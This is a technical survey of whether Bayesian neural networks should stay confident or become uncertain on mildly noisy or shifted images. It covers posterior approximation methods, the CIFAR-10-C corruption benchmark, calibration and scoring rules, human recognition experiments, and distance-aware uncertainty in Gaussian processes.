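# Whether Bayesian posterior methods give sensible uncertainty under mild noise and distribution shift

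## Posteriors, predictions and mild shifts: the terms of the question

A Bayesian neural network predicts with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas an ordinary network uses one trained setting of them. Researchers value Bayesian networks largely for the uncertainty that comes with their predictions. For each photograph, an image classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the largest is its confidence.

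A classifier trained on clean photographs of ten kinds of object is given a grainy photograph of a frog, like one taken in poor light. Anyone can still see that it is a frog. What confidence should the classifier output?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an input is slightly unusual but still clearly recognisable. Wilson (2020) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that more and more functions fit the data as one moves away from it, so uncertainty should grow. Wilson co-authored the 2021 paper too, and the two views need not conflict. Much depends on how far a grainy photograph of a frog is from the training photographs, and on how that distance is measured. The question gained practical importance in 2021, when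 near-exact Bayesian networks turned out to be less accurate than ordinary ones on many corrupted images.

### From a prior to a prediction

Write w for the weights and D for the training data, a set of inputs x with their labels y. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data are in:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) measures how plausible each setting of the weights w is before any data arrive. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the product, over all training examples, of the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct label. The denominator p(D) is the same for every w and makes the posterior integrate to one. A setting therefore has high posterior probability if it labels the training data well and is not implausible under the prior.

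To predict the label of a new input, the Bayesian averages over the posterior:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Every setting of the weights contributes a prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a neural network, so practitioners draw several settings from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average their predictions. If four such settings give the grainy frog a probability of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 of being a frog, the averaged prediction is 0.78, which is much less confident than it would be without the one outlying setting.

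Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights instead of averaging over many. It seeks the setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution, by maximising log p(D|w) + log p(w). With a Gaussian prior, the second term penalises the squared size of the weights, which is known as weight decay. Wilson describes relying on the MAP solution as betting everything on a single hypothesis, and argues that averaging, more than the prior or Bayes' rule, makes a method Bayesian. How much averaging matters depends on the shape of the posterior. If it has one sharp peak, the MAP solution and the model average give nearly the same predictions. Modern networks have far more weights than the data can determine, so many quite different settings fit the training set about equally well, and the two can give different predictions.

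### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. It shows up as disagreement between posterior samples, and more data can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the right model, because the input does not fully determine the label.

The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

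entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + a remainder

The average on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the averaged prediction for a picture is 50% cat and 50% dog, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If every posterior sample predicts 50% for each, all of that entropy is aleatoric. If half the samples give cat a probability of 1 and the other half give dog a probability of 1, all of it is epistemic. Someone who sees only the averaged prediction cannot tell these two cases apart.

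People agree on the label for the grainy frog, so the picture must still contain the information that identifies it, and a model that had learned to handle grain would have little aleatoric uncertainty left. If a Bayesian network is nonetheless very uncertain, the natural reading is that its uncertainty is epistemic and comes from the lack of grainy images in its training data. Grain heavy enough to hide the frog would instead cause aleatoric uncertainty, because further training could not recover the missing information.

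Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses these two words for too many distinct quantities. With a finite training set, the two entropy terms only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave or remove, and the estimates can be badly wrong. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal claimed in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues call this widely repeated claim misleading. The formula does not guarantee this pattern. A high epistemic score shows that the sampled networks disagree about an input, but not necessarily that the input is far from the training data.

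### How researchers approximate the posterior

The methods differ in how faithfully they represent the posterior and in what they cost.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the posterior density, and records that position after each long slide. If run for long enough, it draws from the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reported that a single sample took up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. They presented HMC as a tool for studying posteriors and did not suggest deploying it.

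Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling is related to HMC but needs less computation. It takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data, adds random noise to each step, and keeps some of the parameter settings it passes through as samples. The samples are biased because the method omits the accept-or-reject test that prevents bias in HMC, and because the random choice of batches adds more noise.

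Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, often a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the independence assumption is likely to understate the overall uncertainty, and that such fits tend to settle on one peak of the posterior and miss the rest. The Laplace approximation also uses a Gaussian, centred on the MAP solution, and sets its width from the curvature of the posterior there, so a flat peak gives a wide Gaussian.

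Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a trained network at prediction time, repeats this many times and averages the outputs. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, often five or ten, that are trained separately from different random initial weights. Whether ensembles count as Bayesian depends partly on the definition. Their inventors presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods, while Wilson regards them as a rough Bayesian model average with a few well-placed samples. Each member is still a MAP solution, which matters when inputs change.

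### Four ways for an input to be unusual

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. In symbols, training data come from p_train(x) p(y|x) and test data from p_test(x) p(y|x). The definition doesn't limit the size of the change or require that the new inputs still contain enough information for anyone to label them, so it can cover both a slightly noisy image of a frog and one so noisy that the frog is unrecognizable.

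The central case here is mild corruption, such as adding noise, blur or fog to a test photograph while leaving the object unchanged and still recognizable to people.

A shift to a related domain changes the source of the images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and tested them on STL-10, another collection of natural images. The two sets share nine classes (CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys), and they scored the networks on those nine. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Researchers call both changes "domain shift", but only the first is mild in any ordinary sense.

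New classes are a different kind of case. If a classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object is shown an eleventh, none of its possible answers is correct, and hardly anyone disputes that its predictions should be uncertain.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker computes to fool a particular classifier. They are distinct from mild noise, even though they often leave the picture perfectly recognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over damage that occurs in the world without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small size limit. A network can do well on average and very badly in the worst case, so its failure under attack is weak evidence of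 how it handles camera grain.

The phrase "out-of-distribution" obscures these differences because papers use it inconsistently. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, apply it to both corrupted test images and images of unknown classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that flag unfamiliar inputs, count corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution because a blurry dog should still be recognised as a dog. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the detection literature has no consensus on how to classify such images. So two people who both say that uncertainty should rise out of distribution may be making unrelated claims, one about unknown classes and the other about corrupted images of known classes.

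There is also no sharp line between inside and outside the training distribution. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades images on two eight-level scales, one for change of content and one for change of appearance, and measures each by the distance to the nearest training image in a space of learned features. On these scales, the grainy frog scores low for content and perhaps somewhere in the middle for appearance.

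### CIFAR-10-C and its severity scale

Most of the evidence on mild noise comes from CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released alongside ImageNet-C, its counterpart for larger photographs. They corrupted clean test images by algorithm, so every image keeps its label. The main set has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test networks on corruptions that were not in their training data.

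They also supplied one extra type per group for tuning, for a total of 19. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 of the 19, while Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used 18, so averages over "CIFAR-10-C" from two papers may not cover the same corruption types.

The severity scale needs more caution. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running from "negligible to pulverizing". The levels grade the strength of the damage, not how well people can still name the object, and the same level is not equally hard across types of damage, since fog hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. Papers also differ in the levels they use. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in testing only at severity 5. Izmailov,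 Nicholson and colleagues show severity 4 in their main comparison. Even a sound result at severity 5 may have little bearing on what a network should do with a photograph that everyone can read.

Image size is another limit. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness at that size did not predict robustness on larger images. HMC takes so much compute that researchers have mostly run it on small images.

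### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is the right one, regardless of the model's confidence. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Its negative is a loss, so lower is better. The Brier score, also a loss, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, averaged over classes. Both the log-likelihood and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

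Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It groups predictions into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across buckets, weighting each bucket by its size. A bucket with a mean confidence of 80% adds nothing to the error if 80% of its predictions are right.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a trivial forecaster can score well on it. As an example, suppose four models each classify inputs into ten equally common classes. Each model gives its predicted class the same confidence on every input and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine.

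| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 2.30 | 0.090 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.0200 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.54 | 0.0189 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.0198 |

The first model has learned nothing. It gives every class 10% and is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The second model is far more useful but slightly underconfident. It is right 90% of the time and gives its predicted class 80%, so its calibration error is 0.10. Its log loss is −0.9 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln(0.2/9), about 0.58. ECE alone would rank the first model above the second.

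In the other rows, ECE is nearly the same for the underconfident and overconfident models, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. The two proper scores rank these models differently. Log loss is better for the underconfident model because it penalises confident mistakes heavily, while the Brier score is very slightly better for the overconfident one. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to very small probabilities as a drawback of the log-likelihood, but whether it is one depends on how much harm a confident mistake does.

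Detection scores measure how well a model's uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The most common, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Another is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Both depend only on how the inputs are ranked, not on the level of confidence. A good score on new classes can also hide poor behaviour under mild shift. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), seven detection methods could not reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of corrupted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

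Arbel and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on how to evaluate Bayesian networks, and the grainy frog example suggests one reason. A network that gets 40% of moderately noisy photographs right, and outputs 40% confidence on each, has a calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its uncertainty also rises as its accuracy falls, as Ovadia and colleagues ask, even though people can name nearly all of the objects. A second network that gets 90% right but also outputs 40% confidence has an ECE of 0.50. The first network is therefore better by ECE, but the second is better by log loss, at 1.10 against 1.99 if the remaining probability is again spread evenly. Calibration error does not reveal that the first network fails to recognise most of the objects, and accuracy does not reveal that the second is underconfident.

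## The view that a recognisable input should keep a confident prediction

A person who looks at the grainy photograph of the frog names the animal correctly and feels almost as sure as with the clean one. Neither of the two networks just compared is both accurate and confident. An appendix to *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* makes the fullest case that a Bayesian classifier should match the person. In it, Izmailov and colleagues ask whether it should have been surprising that near-exact Bayesian networks did badly on corrupted images.

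### Why the failure was a surprise

By 2021, several approximate Bayesian methods, as well as HMC, had improved on the MAP solution in both accuracy and uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues therefore consider it out of date to present Bayesian networks, as some people do, as a way to improve uncertainty alone, often with a loss of accuracy. On that older view, the result would be less worrying, because the sensible policy would be to use the uncertainty to flag odd inputs and make no predictions for them, even for pictures that anyone can read.

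They also give several reasons to expect good accuracy on noisy images. The HMC network was more accurate than the MAP solution on clean CIFAR-10 images but far less accurate on pixelated ones, and they would not expect so sharp a reversal from any method while the images remain recognisable. They cite *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by John Miller and colleagues, which found that across many models, accuracy on the original test data usually correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data from a related task. The HMC result departs from this pattern and so needs an explanation. However, the pattern allows exceptions, and it concerns how often a model is right, which leaves open how confident the model should be.

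Many approximate Bayesian methods are more accurate than the MAP solution under shift, which is another reason for this view. One is MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks and averages over samples from all of them. If approximating the full posterior improves on a single solution, a closer approximation ought to help more. This inference assumes that the approximations do better because they are closer to the exact posterior. It fails if their robustness comes from something they keep from ordinary training.

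In reply to those who would use the uncertainty only for flagging, Izmailov and colleagues argue that nobody has to choose between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying shifted ones, because deep ensembles beat the MAP solution at both. They also point out that training and test data rarely come from exactly the same distribution, so a classifier that is useful only on unshifted inputs would have few uses. Needless doubt can also be wasteful. Suppose sending an image to a human checker costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, so that checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a classifier is right on 95% of grainy images but is only 50% confident in each prediction, every image goes to the checker for $1, although trusting the classifier would have cost $0.50 per image on average.

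The uncertainty estimates were not especially good either. On CIFAR-10-C, the standard Bayesian networks had better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP solution on average, but much worse than deep ensembles under heavy corruption. For impulse noise and pixelation at severity 5, they did worse than even the MAP solution on both measures. This undercuts the defence that lower accuracy was a trade-off for reliable uncertainty, although it is doubtful how many images are still recognisable at severity 5.

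Izmailov and colleagues list several reasons for surprise, but only one concerns what uncertainty ought to be. They claim that "I have little idea" is a bad report on a slightly shifted, clearly recognisable image. They treat this as close to self-evident and do not derive it, but one can derive it for an observer who knows how the noise arises.

### An observer who knows the noise

Write x for the clean photograph, x̃ for its noisy version and y for the label. Assume that the noise does not depend on the label once the clean photograph is fixed. Grain from a camera sensor fits this assumption, since the sensor adds the same kind of grain whatever the animal. Then

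p(y|x̃) = ∫ p(y|x,x̃) p(x|x̃) dx = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x̃) dx

The first step averages over every clean photograph x that could have produced the noisy one, x̃. The second drops x̃ from the label probability, because the noise adds no information about the label once the clean photograph is known. By Bayes' rule, the remaining factor p(x|x̃) is proportional to p(x̃|x) p(x), the probability that the noise turns x into x̃ times the prior probability of x.

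The observer averages the label probabilities over the plausible clean photographs. If all of them show frogs, the observer answers "frog" with full confidence, even though the exact photograph, and so its pixels, may remain very uncertain.

A one-dimensional example shows how fast confidence should fall. Let the input be a single number. Two classes, A and B, are equally likely; readings from A scatter around +2 and readings from B around −2, both as Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-odds of A against B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are 4x/0.25 for a reading of x. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance, so the log-odds become 4x̃/(0.25 + s²). For an observed value of 2:

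| Spread of the noise, s | Log-odds for A | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 99.99999% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 62% |

Noise as wide as the scatter within each class halves the log-odds but barely changes confidence. Confidence drops appreciably only when the noise becomes comparable to the gap between the classes. It should fall exactly as fast as the noise destroys information about the label.

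The view does not require a network to keep its clean-image confidence however badly the image is damaged, and the same example shows why. A classifier fitted to clean readings computes the log-odds as 16x̃, even when the readings are noisy. With noise of spread 2, an object from class A may well give a reading of −0.5. The classifier then wrongly gives B a probability of 99.97%, whereas the observer who allows for the noise gives B only 62%.

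A photograph can remain recognisable under more noise than a single number because it contains many readings. Ten independent readings of 2, each with noise of spread 2, would give total log-odds of about 19. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent readings would, but together they can still show the frog clearly when grain has made individual pixels nearly useless.

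The observer does not need to know the noise level exactly. An observer who initially considers spreads of 0.5 and 2 equally likely, and then observes the value 2, ends up 96% confident in A. In a photograph, the observer can also estimate the noise level from the grain. The assumption that the noise is unrelated to the label matters more. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to an old, grainy scanner, the grain is evidence about the diagnosis and the derivation no longer holds.

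Bayesian neural networks that allow for noisy inputs date from the 1990s. Wright (1998), in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty*, noted that Bayesian treatments of neural networks generally assume noise-free inputs, which is unsafe for real measurements. Wright's framework treats the true input as a hidden variable and samples it together with the weights to recover the relation between the noiseless input and the output. When the noise is small and symmetric, the framework adds to the usual error bar one term that depends on the variance of the input noise. In a first-order expansion, noise of variance s² adds roughly (f′)²s² to the variance of the output, where f′ is the slope of the network's output at the input. Small input noise therefore hardly matters where the function is flat. Wright (1999), in *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty*, published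 the method in fuller form, and Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000), in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, followed with theory and applications. All three works require a model of the noise process.

For a classifier with uncertain weights, the corresponding prediction averages over both unknowns:

p(y|x̃,D) = ∫∫ p(y|x,w) p(x|x̃) p(w|D) dx dw

The ordinary Bayesian model average does not integrate over x, so it gives every sampled network the noisy image as if it were clean. In the double integral, the networks receive only plausible clean photographs. These resemble the training data, where the sampled networks mostly agree, so their disagreement about grain does not affect the prediction. This is the best theoretical support for the view, but the observer needs a model of the noise and a model of clean photographs, and a standard image classifier contains neither.

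### Invariance as prior knowledge

It would often be enough to know, more crudely, that faint grain does not change what a picture shows. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) formalises such knowledge as a set of transformations T that leave the label probabilities unchanged, so that p(y|x) = p(y|T(x)) for every training input x. Moving the frog two pixels to the left is one example, and adding faint grain would be another.

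Their theorem has two conditions. The network must be invariant to every transformation in the set, and its epistemic uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the training points and all their transformed copies. They work with two classes and call a prediction confident if its probability is above 1 − ε, where ε might be 0.1. An idealised network gives probability 1 to the correct class on every training point and every transformed copy. Its output is continuous, so around each of these points there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the second condition keeps the probability of either class between ε and 1 − ε, so no prediction there is confident. The network therefore has no adversarial examples, since an adversarial example would need a confident wrong prediction.

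Gal and Smith illustrate invariance with two concentric spheres, one for each class. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point on both. If a network were also invariant to grain, one clean image of a frog would represent all its grainy copies, and those copies would count as close to the training data. The theorem includes the rival idea that uncertainty must grow with distance from the training data, but that distance depends on which changes the model is invariant to.

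Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove that an idealised network exists, and that it is very difficult to define the right transformations for real data. They also say that a model missing an invariance may reject valid inputs without justification. Standard image classifiers lack invariance to grain. Wilson observes that even a vague prior over weights becomes a structured prior over functions once the network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. That structure helps a network cope with an object that has moved, but it does little about noise, so invariance to noise has to be supplied in another way, for instance through the prior.

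Gal and Smith trained a small convolutional network with HMC on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, then either attacked it or added random noise of the same maximum size to its inputs. The attack changed the network's labels about as often as the noise did, and uncertainty rose quickly. They took this as a success because the attack did no better than random noise. An ordinary network, however, mostly kept its predictions under random noise and failed only under attack. For an image that is still recognisable, such as the grainy frog, the ordinary network's behaviour under noise is better.

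### Uncertainty as disagreement among labellers

The way people build image datasets offers another argument for confidence on recognisable inputs. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave an image out if in doubt, and Alex Krizhevsky, who created the dataset, then checked every label. The makers of ImageNet required several crowd workers to agree. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, turns this curation into a simple model. S people label each image independently and guess if it is ambiguous, and the image enters the dataset only if all of them agree. If each person chooses class y with probability p_y, then

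probability of entering with label y = p_y^S

probability of rejection = 1 − Σ p_y^S

where the sum runs over the classes. Take ten labellers. If each has a 99% chance of choosing "frog", the image enters as a frog 90% of the time. At 90% each, it enters 35% of the time. An image that splits people evenly between two classes gets in about once in 500 tries. The presence of an image in the dataset is therefore strong evidence that people agree about it, apart from what its label says.

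Aitchison proposed the model to explain why Bayesian networks often predict better with a cold posterior, one sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. Treating each label as one that S people agreed on unanimously raises the likelihood to the power S, which sharpens the posterior in much the same way. In a test with CIFAR-10H, a set of about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the advantage of cold posteriors almost disappeared once training used all the labels. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) repeats some of these experiments and concludes that curation alone does not explain the effect accurately enough, partly because the weight that removes the effect does not equal the number of labellers. That dispute is about cold posteriors, so it does not undermine the idea that matters for the frog, that a classifier's uncertainty can stand for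 expected disagreement between people.

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, apply the idea to unfamiliar inputs. An image can be unlike anything in the training set and still have a well-defined label, so they want a detector to reject only images without one, such as a radio when the only possible answers are "cat" and "dog". Labellers forced to choose would pick at random, and their disagreement marks the image as one to reject. People agree about the grainy frog, so by this standard it should keep a confident prediction. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the related but broader claim that persistent disagreement among expert labellers often reflects real ambiguity, and that models should learn the whole distribution of labels instead of the majority choice.

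On this view, a network should be uncertain where labellers would disagree, but a curated dataset contains very little information about where that is. Wang and Aitchison show this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of 2,000 points each. A network trained only on those points was nearly certain even far from any data, except in a narrow band around the boundary between the classes. It became uncertain away from the data only after they added outliers marked as having no valid label. However, a network trained with such outliers could learn to treat everything unusual as having no valid label, including noisy pictures of frogs. The image tests don't show whether this happens, because they used random noise, artificial blobs, textures and house numbers, but no noisy pictures of known objects.

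### How well people recognise noisy images

Giving "recognisable" a definite meaning requires showing noisy pictures to people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did this under laboratory conditions in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They added a random amount to every pixel and controlled the range of those amounts, called the noise width. Five observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, boat or chair. Three standard networks, none of them Bayesian, classified the same kinds of picture.

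| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

At a width of 0.1, people lost about five percentage points and VGG-16 lost 46. The brief display probably explains part of the human error on clean pictures. In another comparison of people and networks, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people averaged 99.3% on the validation portion of their test.

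Human accuracy fell at higher noise levels, though, to 45.6% at a width of 0.35 and 16.8% at 0.60, where guessing gives 6.25%. If confidence should match human accuracy in this experiment, a classifier's average confidence should hardly change at a width of 0.1 but should fall to about 45% at 0.35. The networks also erred differently from people. At 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures, while people still spread their answers across the categories.

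In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured people's confidence as well as their accuracy. In their experiment, 145 people made 28,997 classifications of 4,800 images and rated their confidence in each classification as low, medium or high. The images had four levels of phase noise, which scrambles the alignment of the wave patterns that make up a picture. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and it also varied systematically with stated confidence. People's confidence is therefore informative about how likely they are to be right, as an ideal observer's would be.

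However, people can miss usable information in a noisy picture. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reuses these images with networks trained for one pass on noisy pictures. People did better than the networks at the lowest noise level, but most of the networks did better than people at the highest. Human recognition is good evidence that a picture contains usable information, but we can infer much less from a failure to recognise it.

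Both experiments made people choose a category, which mixes guesses with real recognition. In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) let people abstain. They cropped or corrupted images at intensities from 1 to 10 and collected 134 answers per image, each either one of ten mammals or an abstention. An image is recognisable in the sense this view needs if nearly everyone answers "zebra", but not if half abstain, even if the other half are all correct. Lee and colleagues score a classifier by how closely its output matches the whole distribution of answers, including abstentions. This is a stricter test than a comparison with CIFAR-10H, because the CIFAR-10H labels describe uncorrupted images. David uses the CIFAR-10H comparison to check an approximate posterior in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*.

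### Knowledge the training set may not contain

All these measurements define "recognisable" by what people can do, and people have a lifetime of visual experience. A CIFAR-10 network has only its prior and 50,000 clean photographs. Suppose the network ignores grain under one setting of its weights, but under another treats grain as a sign of fur and labels the noisy frog a cat. If both settings give the same probabilities on every clean training image, they have the same likelihood, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. Unless the prior favours the first setting, a posterior that leaves the frog's label uncertain accurately reflects what the prior and the data leave open.

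Defenders of the view can reply that people do not need experience of a particular noise either. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, point out that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti still recognises objects at a carnival parade. Their experiments included 82,880 human trials across twelve kinds of image manipulation, many of which no observer could have met before. The 2017 study had already tried distortions from a purpose-built image-scrambling tool, and at one intermediate setting people were right 75.3% of the time and the networks 38.3%. These results show that people can recognise objects through unfamiliar damage, but the human visual system was shaped by evolution and years of varied experience, so they do not show that the same ability can be learned from 50,000 clean photographs.

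The disagreement is about whose knowledge a classifier's uncertainty should reflect. The person who builds the classifier knows that grain is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a frog. If good uncertainty reflects everything the builder knows, a network that loses confidence because of grain has a faulty model, and Gal and Smith's remark about unjustified rejection applies to it. The same loss of confidence may be correct if good uncertainty only has to follow from the network's own prior and data. The first meaning is the useful one for deciding whether to rely on a classifier, but it requires a prior that contains more of the builder's knowledge than a standard prior does.

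Adding one kind of noise to the training images does not necessarily prepare a network for other kinds. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images and found that they surpassed people on the exact distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to people.

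## The view that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data

The opposing view is that a model's confidence should fall as inputs move away from the training data. It starts from failures like that of Geirhos and colleagues' network, which did badly on uniform noise even though the pictures looked easy. Training shows how inputs relate to labels only where there are training inputs, and the learned relation may fail elsewhere.

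### The case for caution

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, turned this caution into a theorem, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, gave a longer version. They divide all possible inputs into the training domain and everything outside it. Even unlimited data from inside the domain do not constrain the labels outside, unless one assumes that the two regions are alike. A forecaster unwilling to assume this can still choose the forecast with the best worst-case score. For the Brier score, the log loss and a broader family of proper scoring rules, that forecast is unique:

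p(y|x) = p(y|x, inside) P(inside) + (1/K) P(outside)

Here K is the number of classes. The forecaster trusts the model inside the domain and gives every class the same probability outside it.

With ten classes, equal probabilities give a log loss of ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the label turns out to be. Any other forecast gives some class less than 10%, so its worst-case loss is higher. For example, a forecast of 99% for "frog", with the rest spread evenly, has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 6.80 if it is wrong.

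Confident errors can also do far more harm than needless warnings. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model that predicts the course of a cancer confidently identifies one type when the patient has another that needs completely different treatment. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as having a human check the prediction, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. Few people could claim to know that a classifier is more than 99.9% accurate on a kind of image that was not in its training data. Averaging over several networks may not help, because they may all make the same confident mistake.

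The theorem's weakness is that it assumes an adversarial worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that predicting equal probabilities is conservative, because it assumes the true label is always as far as possible from the prediction. They give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained on ordinary trucks, where unequal probabilities would still be sensible. The grainy frog is an even clearer exception, since its label has not changed.

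In their own 2020 experiments, an ordinary network classified 72.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, with a log loss of 1.06. Assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes would have given a log loss of 2.30. Even a fixed confidence of 99% gives a lower log loss than equal probabilities once accuracy is above about 66%. Equal probabilities are therefore a poor policy for these corruptions on average, despite their worst-case guarantee.

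However, the formula also allows partial doubt. If a network gives "frog" a probability of 98% and the photograph has a 90% chance of belonging to the training domain, the combined forecast is 89%. If that chance is 50%, the forecast is 54%. So the formula can give a fairly confident answer about the grainy frog, provided that the model can estimate how likely the photograph is to belong to the domain.

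Liu and colleagues argue that this estimate requires distance awareness, meaning that some measure of the model's uncertainty must depend monotonically on the average distance from the input to the training inputs, under a metric that suits the data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest training input instead. The choice matters when the data have a gap. If half the training inputs are at −3 and half at +3, the average distance is 3 everywhere from −3 to +3, including at the training inputs. The nearest distance rises from 0 at the training inputs to 3 in the middle of the gap, where caution is most needed.

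### Gaussian processes, where variance follows distance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so how much knowing one value says about the other. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

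where s² is the prior variance of the function and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance one must move before the function can change much. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call such a kernel isotropic, because it depends only on the distance between the inputs. Other kernels need not track distance at all.

Their chapter *Regression* derives the posterior. For a new input x*, the function's value has a Gaussian distribution with

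mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The vector k* contains the covariances between the new input and each training input, K contains the covariances among the training inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise on the training labels y, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is its prior value minus the amount by which the training data reduce uncertainty about the function at x*.

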